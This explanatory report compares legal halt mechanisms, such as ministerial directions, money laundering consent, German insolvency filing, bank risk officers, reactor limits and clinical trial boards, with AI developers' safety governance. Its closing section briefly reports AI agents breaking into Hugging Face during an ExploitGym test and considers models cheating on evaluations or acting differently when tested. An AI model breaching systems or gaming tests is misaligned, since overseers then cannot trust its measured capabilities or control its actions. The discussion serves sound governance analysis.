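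The officer must then carry out the instruction, and responsibility for the decision passes to the minister. The correspondence goes to the Treasury and to Parliament's auditor, who tells the committee of MPs that examines public spending. The government normally publishes the correspondence, but can delay doing so if the matter is confidential.

In April 2022 the Home Office's permanent secretary, Matthew Rycroft, told the home secretary, Priti Patel, that he lacked the evidence to show that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would be good value for money. The plan depended on deterring other people from crossing the English Channel, and nobody could reliably estimate how many it would deter. Patel issued a direction to proceed, and the scheme went ahead. When a new government cancelled it in July 2024, four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily, and ministers put the cost at £700 million.

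Rycroft's objection put his doubts on record at the start and made clear who had overruled them, though it did not save the money. A minister may also drop a weak proposal to avoid signing a direction, and the public would seldom hear about it. Directions are not always a sign of bad judgement. In 2020 ministers signed a series of them for emergency pandemic schemes because officials could not establish in time whether the schemes were good value.

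Under a direction, the objection delays spending only until the minister signs, which may take a few hours. A section 114 report stops new agreements while the council considers the officer's reasons, which can take up to three weeks, before it can overrule them. The freeze is better suited to a commitment that nobody can reverse, such as a 50-year loan, while a direction is better when delay could do serious harm, as it could have in the pandemic.

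A minister who signs a direction is also solely responsible for it, whereas dozens of councillors share responsibility when a council rejects its finance officer's report. OpenAI's chief executive can likewise overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, but no rule requires him to publish the group's objection or his reasons.

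## Company officers and directors who must report or stop

In Britain, a bank's nominated officer for money laundering can hold up a customer's payment and can go to prison for approving it too soon. Unlike a council, the bank is run for profit, and it may lose the customer by waiting. The officer's power covers only particular transactions, and company law seldom gives an employee broader power. German directors must act when the whole company becomes insolvent. A bank's chief risk officer has a job closer to that of a safety chief at an AI developer, but usually has to persuade somebody else to stop.

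### How a nominated officer stops a payment

Suppose a small café's account receives £40,000 from an unknown company, and the owner asks the bank to send the money abroad that afternoon. A bank employee who suspects money laundering must report it to the bank's nominated officer as soon as practicable. In R v Da Silva (2006), the Court of Appeal set a low threshold for suspicion, defining it as thinking there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the relevant facts exist.

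The officer then decides whether to report to the National Crime Agency, which receives these reports for the whole country. Under section 331 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the officer commits an offence by failing to report when there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if the officer suspected nothing. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the court must consider whether the officer followed approved industry guidance.

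If sending the money might itself amount to laundering, a report is not enough, and the officer also asks the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which the Act calls consent. *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025), the agency's guidance on these requests and similar ones about terrorist finance, requires the officer to describe a specific future payment that the firm can prevent. The agency won't consider a choice between two possible payments, and it won't advise a firm on what to do with the money.

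The bank must then wait for the agency's reply during a notice period of seven working days, which starts on the first working day after the request. The agency considers the funds frozen during that time. If the agency grants the request, the bank may send the money at once. If the agency does not reply by the end of the period, section 335 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 treats the bank as having consent.

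A refusal starts a 31-day moratorium, counted from the day the officer receives it. This gives the police time to ask a court to freeze or seize the money. *Circular 008/2018* (2018) explains that a court can extend the moratorium by up to 31 days at a time, to a maximum of 186 extra days. If the moratorium runs out and no court order covers the money, the officer may approve the payment without the agency's consent.

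Restarting therefore depends mostly on time passing. Nobody has to show that the café's money is clean, and the agency warns firms that even an explicit grant does not mean it approves the payment. A grant only protects them from prosecution for the main laundering offences.

### The officer's personal liability

Under section 336 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a nominated officer can go to prison for up to five years for approving a payment before one of these conditions is met, if they know or suspect that the payment involves criminal property. Casinos also need nominated officers, and according to guidance from their regulator, the Gambling Commission, failing to report carries the same maximum sentence.

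Even if a chief executive who wants to keep the café's business orders the officer to approve the payment, anyone who sends the money while suspecting it came from crime may commit a laundering offence, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. No comparable criminal penalty applies to overriding an objection from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

The company still chooses the officer. Companies covered by the money laundering regulations must appoint one and tell their supervisor who it is within 14 days, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook. But the Act gives the officer no fixed term or special dismissal procedure, so an officer who loses the job for reporting would have to rely on general employment and whistleblowing law.

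Customers have little chance of overturning a freeze. According to the legal briefing *Money laundering*, the Court of Appeal held in 2017 that courts should not intervene during the notice period and moratorium when a bank suspects the money and has asked for consent. Allen & Overy's *Courts can side step consent regime under POCA but not often* describes the exception to this rule as narrow and gives the example of a bank that has acted in bad faith.

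A bank may still have to defend the officer's suspicion years later. Jayesh Shah, a customer of HSBC's private bank, sued for more than $300 million after the bank delayed several of his transfers in 2006 and 2007 while it sought consent. The High Court rejected the claim in 2012 because it accepted that the officer's suspicion had been genuine. Parliament later confirmed that a firm is not liable in civil law for reporting a suspicion in good faith.

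### Requests, refusals and defensive reports

The National Crime Agency received 57,081 requests in the year to March 2024 and refused 2,881 of them, about 5%, according to its *SARs* (suspicious activity reports) *Annual Report* (2024). It later granted 906 of the refused requests. Decisions took 3.1 days on average, so most customers waited much less than the full notice period.

The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) lists 57,666 requests for the following year, out of 866,616 reports of all kinds. The authorities obtained 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and similar measures, covering a record £382.6 million. But one request accounted for more than £103 million of this, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Without it, the total would have been close to the £272.7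 million of two years earlier.

Anti-money-laundering law encourages officers to report too much. An officer who fails to report can go to prison, while one who reports unnecessarily usually faces only some paperwork and an annoyed customer. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, identified defensive reporting as a problem in 2019. The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if penalties for missing a launderer are too high, banks report so many transactions that investigators can no longer tell which ones matter.

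Small payments give the clearest evidence. In 2024 firms made about 23,000 requests for sums between £1,000 and £3,000, and the agency refused 182, or 0.8%. These refusals led to £209,565 being seized or frozen, about 0.1% of the money denied to suspects through such requests that year. The figures come from Hansard's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025), the record of a House of Lords debate on raising an exemption for smaller sums. The government raised the exemption from £1,000 to £3,000 that July, so banks can now process many smaller payments without asking, though they must still report their suspicions.

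A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the other 95% of suspicions were wrong. The SRA's *SARs regime good practice FAQ*, guidance for solicitors, says the agency should generally refuse consent only when a criminal investigation aimed at restraining the property is likely or already under way, so an officer may be right about a launderer whom the police have no time to pursue.

Earlier increases in the exemption threshold suggest that raising it can reduce the number of requests without reducing the number of useful ones. Requests fell by 23% in the year to March 2024, after the threshold rose from £250 to £1,000, while refusals increased, which the agency attributes to better-directed reports. But criminals can split a large transfer into payments below the limit, as Lord Davies of Gower pointed out in the debate.

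The system can handle so many requests because a mistaken halt usually delays one payment for a few days. If a nominated officer at an AI company stopped a training run on a suspicion that was merely "more than fanciful", the halt would be much more disruptive, and the officer would probably face much more pressure not to do it again.

### German directors and insolvency

Section 15a of Germany's Insolvency Code requires the directors of a limited company to apply for insolvency proceedings without culpable delay. They have at most three weeks after the company becomes illiquid, or six weeks after it becomes over-indebted.

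A company is illiquid when it cannot pay debts that are due. Courts generally presume illiquidity if the company is short of 10% or more of the money it owes on those debts and can't close the gap within three weeks. A company is over-indebted when its assets no longer cover its liabilities, unless it is more likely than not to continue in business for the next 12 months. Directors can use the time allowed for filing to attempt a rescue, but they must file sooner if there is no serious prospect of one.

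The duty to file for insolvency falls on every managing director individually, even if the company has put a colleague in charge of its finances. Shareholders cannot release a director from this duty. A director can therefore file without a vote, though proving that the company is insolvent may be difficult without the other directors' cooperation.

Once the company is insolvent, even before anyone files for insolvency, section 15b requires directors to stop all payments except those a prudent manager would make. During the weeks allowed for a rescue, the permitted payments can include wages, electricity and other costs of keeping the business running. If the directors miss the filing deadline, the law generally treats further payments as imprudent. Filing doesn't necessarily close the business, since a court-appointed administrator can keep it trading while looking for a buyer.

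Directors who make forbidden payments must repay the company from their own money, unless they can show that its creditors lost less than the amount paid. A supplier who agreed to a contract after the directors should have filed can sue them for the resulting loss. Filing late carries up to three years in prison if deliberate and up to one year if negligent. A conviction for deliberate late filing also bars a person from managing a limited company for five years.

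A late insolvency filing is fairly easy to discover afterwards. The administrator takes over the company's books and can work out when the company ran out of money. Administrators have a strong reason to look, because any money they recover from directors goes towards paying the creditors. Insolvency courts also notify prosecutors, who can check whether the directors filed on time. An AI developer that trains a dangerous model without causing an accident may never face a similar examination.

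Directors have some control over when they must file, because an optimistic 12-month forecast can postpone the duty. They may later have to defend that forecast in court. Woking's finance officer was similarly optimistic about the council's loans to its companies.

The German parliament has also relaxed the duty to file for insolvency when it would have affected many companies at once. In March 2020 it suspended the duty for many businesses hit by the pandemic. During the energy crisis it shortened the forecast period for over-indebtedness from 12 months to four and extended that filing deadline from six weeks to eight, until the end of 2023. There was a good case for both changes, because a temporary shock might have forced otherwise sound companies to file. But they show that legislators may relax even a fixed statutory deadline when enough companies are about to miss it.

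### What chief risk officers can do

A chief risk officer leads the bank staff who monitor and challenge risk-taking, the second line in the three lines model. The officer may refuse a particular loan or trade if the bank's own rules allow it. If the officer thinks the whole bank is lending too much, the law usually provides no equivalent of a section 114 report, so the officer has to convince the chief executive or the board.

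Regulators have concentrated on getting the chief risk officer's warnings to the board. US Federal Reserve rules require large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Britain has gone somewhat further by creating a criminal offence for senior managers. Since March 2016, a senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail. The offence also covers a manager who could have taken steps to prevent the decision and did not. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the failure and behaved far worse than could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. These conditions are so hard to meet that the offence probably has little effect on ordinary disagreements about risk. It also applies only after a bank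 has failed.

#### Evidence from American banks

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, provides the best-known evidence that strong risk officers make a difference. It covers just over 70 large, publicly listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010, and combines several measures into an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was.

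The index included whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the experience of the directors on the board's risk committee and how often the committee met. Pay served as an estimate of the officer's power, since a bank that pays its risk officer a small fraction of what it pays other executives probably doesn't give the officer's objections much weight.

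The main measure of risk was the average return on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index score before the financial crisis had smaller losses on such days during the crisis, fewer bad loans and better performance. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower risk in the next.

This does not prove that the officers caused the difference, because cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution. But this comparison can't fully rule out that a board became more cautious and therefore both strengthened its risk officer and cut its lending.

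Who the officer reports to may also matter. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's result, but the same doubt applies, because banks that choose this arrangement may also differ from others in other ways.

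Later research found that appointing a risk officer can backfire. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks that appointed chief risk officers then held more of the new, complex derivatives that regulators had hoped these officers would limit. The researchers suggest that the officers often saw their job as increasing returns for a given amount of risk, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk.

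The findings are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk staff's power and independence, while the later study looked at the effect of creating the post. Creating a post with little authority could reassure everyone else in the company without restraining anyone. AI developers run the same risk if they appoint a safety chief to satisfy an auditor.

Even a powerful officer depends on honest measurements. Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months before January 2023, while interest rates were rising, and it collapsed that March. The Federal Reserve's review found that when the bank's models showed too much exposure to rising rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the exposure. A permanent risk officer might have objected to those changes.

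### Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, from 2002 to 2004. His job included checking whether the bank's divisions followed the rules, though he was not the chief risk officer. He later told Parliament's Treasury Committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him in late 2004 as part of a reorganisation. Moore challenged the dismissal under whistleblowing law, and HBOS settled the claim with a payment and a confidentiality agreement.

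The bank nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived through a takeover by Lloyds TSB and a government rescue. Moore made his allegations public in February 2009. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the banking regulator, the Financial Services Authority, denied them but resigned from that post the same week. HBOS said it had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's claims at the time, and that KPMG had not upheld them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which made its findings less persuasive to critics.

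Whatever Crosby's reasons, he could remove the person who was objecting, and the public learned of the objection only after the damage was done. The settlement gave Moore some compensation but did not slow the bank down. Whistleblowing law usually pays people for losing their jobs rather than making the company act on what they reported.

It is much less certain that HBOS would have survived if Moore had stayed. His best-known warnings were about how staff sold products to ordinary customers, but most of the losses that brought down the bank came from corporate lending, its Irish and Australian businesses, and its investments. An officer with a secure job and the power to stop retail sales might have prevented some mis-selling without stopping the loans that did the most damage.

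A parliamentary commission made a broader criticism in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), calling the bank's risk function "a cardinal area of weakness". Successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk management, had less influence than the heads of the divisions, and knew their future careers lay elsewhere in the bank. Protecting them from dismissal would not have helped much, because they could expect to do better by staying on good terms with the executives they were supposed to challenge.

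Rules on dismissal have since become stricter. In 2009 the Walker Review of British bank governance recommended that banks should need their board's agreement to remove the chief risk officer, and European Union law has required something similar since 2014. This gives the officer a chance to explain a dispute to the directors. Similarly, an English council can now dismiss its finance officer only after a vote of the full council. Such a rule would not protect an officer whose board supports the chief executive's plans, and the HBOS board had approved the strategy of rapid growth.

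### Directors' duty to monitor in Delaware

Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI Group, are incorporated in Delaware, where courts can hold directors liable for failing to watch for serious dangers. This is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that its employees rewarded doctors for referring patients. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system that brings them important information.

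Shareholders who sue must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness. They can do this by showing that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and knowingly ignored the information they got from it. The court in Caremark thought this might be the hardest kind of claim in company law to win, and for two decades judges dismissed most such claims early.

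Marchand v. Barnhill lent credibility to claims that directors had failed to monitor a serious risk. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries carried listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. Blue Bell made almost nothing except ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to it. Managers had received several worrying test results that never reached the directors. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk that is "mission critical".

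Two years later, a Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on managers to raise problems when they chose to. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the court confirmed that executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. Under that duty, a chief safety officer at an AI developer would probably have to report serious warning signs upwards.

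Shareholders can prove a missing system much more easily than a bad decision, because they can obtain board minutes and show that safety never appeared in them. If the minutes record that directors heard about the danger, discussed it and decided to carry on, the business judgement rule usually protects them. Under this rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out terribly. Judges reason that they are not well equipped to assess business risks in hindsight, and that directors would become too timid if they had to pay for every mistake.

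A court used the same approach in 2009 to reject a claim against Citigroup's directors. Shareholders argued that the board had ignored clear signs of trouble in the market for risky mortgages. The court said that misjudging a business risk is different from failing to stop employees from breaking the law, and it dismissed most of the case.

Directors of an AI developer who let a lawful but dangerous training run continue, after a proper discussion, would have a strong defence. Their defence would be weaker if they knew that the run broke the company's published framework and therefore California's SB 53, because Delaware law does not let directors choose to break the law for profit. This gives developers another reason to promise less in their frameworks.

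The duty does give boards a reason to create a safety committee, demand regular reports and keep minutes, all of which the White House accord also encourages. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, so it would be hard to accuse it of having no oversight system. Shareholders could still ask whether the alert of 27 June should have reached that committee, but they would have to prove that directors knowingly neglected their duty, and the staff's failure to pass on a warning would not prove that alone.

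Caremark claims also come too late to stop a training run or a release. Shareholders normally sue after the company has suffered a loss, and any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

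## Safety officers, reactor limits and clinical trial boards

Shareholders usually sue directors after something has gone wrong, but some safety rules in medicine and nuclear power let people stop work earlier. American hospitals that use radioactive material must appoint an officer with authority to halt unsafe operations. When a reactor no longer meets certain licence conditions, the nuclear plant must shut it down or apply a listed remedy. In clinical trials, committees of outside experts study the results while patients are still taking the drug, and can recommend ending the trial.

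Frontier developers could copy parts of all three arrangements, because they can test a model at checkpoints during training. Much depends on whether those tests measure the danger well enough to justify a halt.

### The radiation safety officer

Hospitals that use radioactive material to treat cancer or make images of the body need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in most states, from a state agency with similar rules. The NRC's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* (section 35.24 of its regulations) requires management to appoint a radiation safety officer, who must agree in writing to be responsible for carrying out the hospital's radiation protection programme. Management must also put the officer's authority and duties in writing. The NRC's *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires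 the hospital to keep both documents.

With those papers on file, it is hard for an officer to claim later that safety was a colleague's job, or for a manager to claim that the officer had no right to interfere. OpenAI has never identified who decided to let its ExploitGym test continue after the alert of 27 June.

Management must give the radiation safety officer enough authority, "organizational freedom", time and resources to identify safety problems, start or recommend corrections, stop unsafe operations, and verify that the corrections were made. If a nurse spills a radioactive drug in a treatment room, for example, the officer can close the room, have it cleaned and measure the radiation again before patients return. A model appointment letter from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) describes this power as "shutting down operations, when justified, to maintain radiation safety".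 It also lets the officer bar unqualified employees from using radioactive material.

The radiation safety officer may hand tasks to an associate but keeps the authority and responsibility. If the officer is away, a temporary replacement with the same qualifications can serve for up to 60 days a year, and the hospital must notify the NRC. Hospitals with several kinds of radiation treatment also need an oversight committee that includes the officer, a nurse, a user of each kind of material, and a manager who is neither a user nor the officer.

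Section 35.24 doesn't define "unsafe", provide a procedure for disputes between the officer and the chief executive, or protect the officer from dismissal. Management also decides what resources are sufficient, subject to inspection, whereas an English council must give its finance officer the resources the officer considers sufficient. But a hospital normally needs the regulator to amend its licence before it changes officers, so it can't quietly appoint somebody more obliging and less qualified.

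The officer's job is easier because people can measure radiation. Staff wear badges that record their exposure, and federal rules limit an adult worker to 50 millisieverts a year. An officer who closes a room can show a sceptical surgeon the reading. The halt also usually affects only one room, perhaps for an afternoon. An officer with the same written powers at an AI developer would have much weaker measurements to justify stopping far more expensive work.

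### How a reactor limit works

The NRC settles many of these judgements before a reactor starts up. Each licence contains technical specifications, which engineers derive from an analysis of how the plant could fail. *Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of the federal rules (eCFR), describes what they must contain.

The strictest reactor limits are safety limits, which protect the barriers that keep radioactive material inside by restricting variables such as temperature and pressure. If the reactor exceeds one, the operators must shut it down, notify the NRC and find the cause. They may not restart it until the NRC agrees. Automatic devices must act early enough to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit.

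Limiting conditions for operation come below these and set the minimum equipment and performance that the plant needs to run safely. When the plant fails to meet one, the operators must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy the specifications permit. Many conditions require working backup equipment, and according to an NRC notice, operators who lose a backup must act within a specified time.

The rules on cooling-water leaks show how the deadlines work. An older edition of the NRC specifications for H. B. Robinson Unit 2, a reactor in South Carolina, allowed leakage of one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. Operators had four hours to reduce a bigger leak. If they failed, they had six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby and 36 to bring it to cold shutdown. The specifications allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, the metal that holds in the hot, pressurised water,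 and operators who found any did not get the four hours to reduce it.

The people on shift therefore don't have to weigh the danger against the cost of a lost day's electricity. They can shut down or apply the listed remedy, but they can't invent their own. The company can ask for a looser limit, but the NRC must approve it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also makes stopping the default once a deadline passes, although OpenAI can change the rule without outside approval. The reactor specifications also require regular tests and inspections to check that the plant is within its limits.

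### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, had the same two leakage limits. In March 2002 workers there found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Corrosion had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining that was never meant to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

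The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode steel. Some of the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid, had cracked and were leaking this water. From 1995 to mid-1998, unidentified leakage at the plant was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. It then rose sharply, mostly because of a faulty valve, which the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired in 1999. The rate then settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, several times the old level but far below the limit of one gallon. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute.

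The ban on leaks through the pressure boundary was strict enough to have prevented the damage, but it applied only once somebody found a leak. Nobody could inspect the nozzles while the reactor was running. The danger depended on how much steel was missing from the lid, and the plant had no instrument to measure that.

Engineers had some warning that this could happen. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes earlier tests in which boric acid solutions, leaking too slowly for plants to measure directly, corroded steel at up to about four inches a year. Davis-Besse ran for two years between refuelling shutdowns, so at that rate the lid could have corroded through between inspections. In 1993 the NRC suggested that the industry consider more sensitive leak detectors. One available system could detect a leak of 0.001 gallons a minute,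 but no American plant installed it.

Meanwhile, boric acid and rust kept clogging the plant's existing radiation monitors, putting them out of action hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. FirstEnergy changed filters, moved the sampling points and installed air cleaners. In 1999 it also obtained a licence amendment that relaxed a requirement to shut down when too many of these monitors were out of service. The clogging was evidence of a leak, but the company treated it as a maintenance problem and the NRC's inspectors didn't recognise what it meant.

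#### The argument over seven weeks

In spring 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks in the nozzles of a similar reactor in South Carolina. That August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

NRC staff thought Davis-Besse was probably leaking already, since all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. They drafted an order to shut the reactor down. But the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak to rely on the licence's ban on operating with one, and it couldn't get that proof without a shutdown, which GAO calls a "Catch-22".

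FirstEnergy then offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order. One of its officials described the measures as "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

The decision rested partly on a risk estimate. The NRC put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying them gives about 1 in 18,500 a year, which the agency converted to roughly 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks. (Scaling the annual figure by time gives about 1 in 140,000.) GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion of the lid, and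 that the agency hadn't calculated the estimate's margin of error. Even this low estimate exceeded the level of risk that the NRC generally accepts.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency denied this, and GAO found no records that settled the matter. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the reactor running.

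The seven weeks did no harm. In a preliminary analysis, the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months. The NRC was much stricter about the restart than it had been about the shutdown. FirstEnergy had to replace the lid, correct the programmes that had failed and satisfy an NRC panel. This took two years and cost about $640 million, including replacement electricity.

Davis-Besse also shows how reluctant a regulator can be to order a halt on its own judgement. In the 28 years to 2004, the NRC ordered an operating power plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Plants shut down much more often because of their written limits, which apply without anyone having to argue for the shutdown first.

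### Committees that see a trial's results early

In a typical clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a placebo and compare the results. If one group is clearly doing better halfway through, continuing would leave the other patients on the worse option, so somebody has to look at the results early. But if the researchers or the sponsor (the company or public body responsible for the trial) can see which group is ahead, they may treat patients differently or stop the trial when it suits them best.

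Many trials therefore give the job to a data monitoring committee. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a lecture from a University of Washington summer institute, describes a panel of three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, who typically meet once or twice a year. Unlike the people running the study, the committee knows which patients received which treatment. In the British cancer trial described in *Frailty-adjusted therapy in Transplant Non-Eligible patients with newly diagnosed Multiple Myeloma*, only the committee and two named statisticians see the second set of interim results with the treatments identified.

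The committee makes recommendations, and someone else decides whether to follow them. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* gives the final decision to a steering group. According to SISCER, sponsors almost always accept a recommendation. A sponsor that refused to stop a harmful trial would have to explain its refusal to ethics committees and regulators, and later perhaps to patients in court. This pressure can give a recommendation nearly as much weight as a veto.

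### Why five looks need stricter boundaries

A useless drug will sometimes appear to work because, by luck, the healthier patients ended up in the group that received it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of such a false alarm, but the risk is 5% only if they look at the results once. If they look several times and stop as soon as a result passes the usual test, the risk rises above 5%.

With five equally spaced looks, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to 14.2%. It would be 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the looks were independent, but each look includes the patients from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. Ten looks raise the risk to 19.3% and twenty to 24.8%. The risk also rises when technology companies compare two versions of a web page and keep checking which is ahead. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* measured this problem in simulations.

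The solution is to demand stronger evidence at each look and set the standard before the trial begins. Statisticians express the evidence as a z-score, the difference between the groups divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. With a single look, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction meets the 5% standard. The O'Brien–Fleming method, published in 1979, starts with a high boundary and lowers it as data build up. For five looks, the boundary at look *i* is 4.562 divided by the square root of *i*.

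| Look | Share of the planned data | Boundary (z-score) | Chance of a result this high at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | 0.00025% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 0.42% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 1.13% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 2.07% |

Together these boundaries keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 2.5% in one direction, or about 5% in both.

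In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 patients, half receive a drug and half a placebo, and a committee checks the results after every 200 patients. At the third check, 45 of 300 patients on the placebo have died (15%), compared with 27 of 300 on the drug (9%). The difference is 6 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.65 points, and dividing the first number by the second gives a z-score of 2.26. A researcher who ignored the earlier checks would declare success, because 2.26 is above the usual threshold of 1.96. The committee's boundary at this check is 2.634, so the trial continues. At the fourth check, 60 of 400 patients on the placebo and 35 of 400 on the drug have died. The z-score is now 2.73, above the boundary of 2.281, and the committee can recommend stopping.

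A trial in France and the United States tested whether the drug AZT stopped mothers from passing HIV to their babies. It planned to enroll 636 pairs of mothers and infants. After 363 births, 40 infants in the placebo group had HIV, compared with 13 in the AZT group, which gives a z-score of 4.03. That score would pass every boundary on the five-look scale except the first. The trial stopped early in 1994, and the researchers offered AZT to the women in the placebo group.

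Other methods divide the risk differently. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same boundary at every look, which is 2.413 for five looks. This makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end must clear 2.413 instead of 2.040, and Pocock later recommended against it. Other statisticians have since worked out how to set boundaries for looks at irregular intervals. They decide in advance how much of the total risk the trial may use up by each stage, then calculate each boundary when the look takes place.

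### The hormone trial that stopped in 2002

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested whether hormone pills protected older women from heart disease. One of its trials gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen and progestin or a placebo, with a planned average follow-up of 8.5 years. *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer* reports that the main outcomes to monitor under the protocol were coronary heart disease for benefit and breast cancer for harm.

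In 2000 and 2001 the monitoring board recommended telling the women that the pills probably didn't protect the heart. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* reports that the board let the trial continue because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the board recommended stopping the trial. The breast cancer result had a z-score of 3.19 in the direction of harm, beyond the boundary of 2.32 for that interim analysis. A combined index of the main diseases and deaths also pointed towards harm.

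Women on the hormones had developed breast cancer at a rate 26% higher than women on the placebo, with a margin of error from no increase to a 59% increase. *State of the evidence 2017* gives the same figures. That was about 38 cases a year per 10,000 women, compared with 30 among women on the placebo. The added risk to each woman was small, but these were healthy people taking a pill to prevent disease.

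A z-score of 3.19 may look surprisingly high when that margin reaches down to "no increase". It came from the test in the protocol, which gave more weight to cancers that appeared later because the planners expected any effect on cancer to take years. If the board had picked that test after seeing the results, critics could fairly have accused it of choosing a test to get the answer it wanted.

The board also limited its 2002 halt to one trial. A parallel trial was comparing oestrogen alone with a placebo in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, and the board let it continue because its results were still unclear. That trial ended early in 2004, and later analysis found fewer breast cancers among the women taking oestrogen than among those taking the placebo. Researchers might never have learned this if the board had stopped all the hormone research in 2002.

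### Whether tests at training checkpoints could do the same job

Halts of this kind work best when there is a measurable quantity, a rule written beforehand, access to the data, and someone whose pay does not depend on the work continuing. The trial board has all four. The radiation officer has good measurements but is paid by the hospital, and the Davis-Besse reactor had a prior rule but the wrong measurement. AI developers can already test a model at checkpoints during training and have written thresholds, so they have part of what they need.

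#### What the scores measure

Measurement is the weakest part. Anthropic's quick biology tests measured what a model knew, so a high score didn't show that the model could help someone make a weapon. The slower laboratory trial that Anthropic supported tested this more directly, but its results were still ambiguous.

A low score can be just as misleading. Some of Anthropic's early tests may have understated its models' abilities because staff left out basic techniques for drawing them out. OpenAI had only indirect tests to support its view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

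A model can also get a high score by cheating. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had found and submitted the ExploitGym answers, their scores would have overstated their skill at the tasks, even though the break-in was itself evidence of dangerous ability. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring a water leak.

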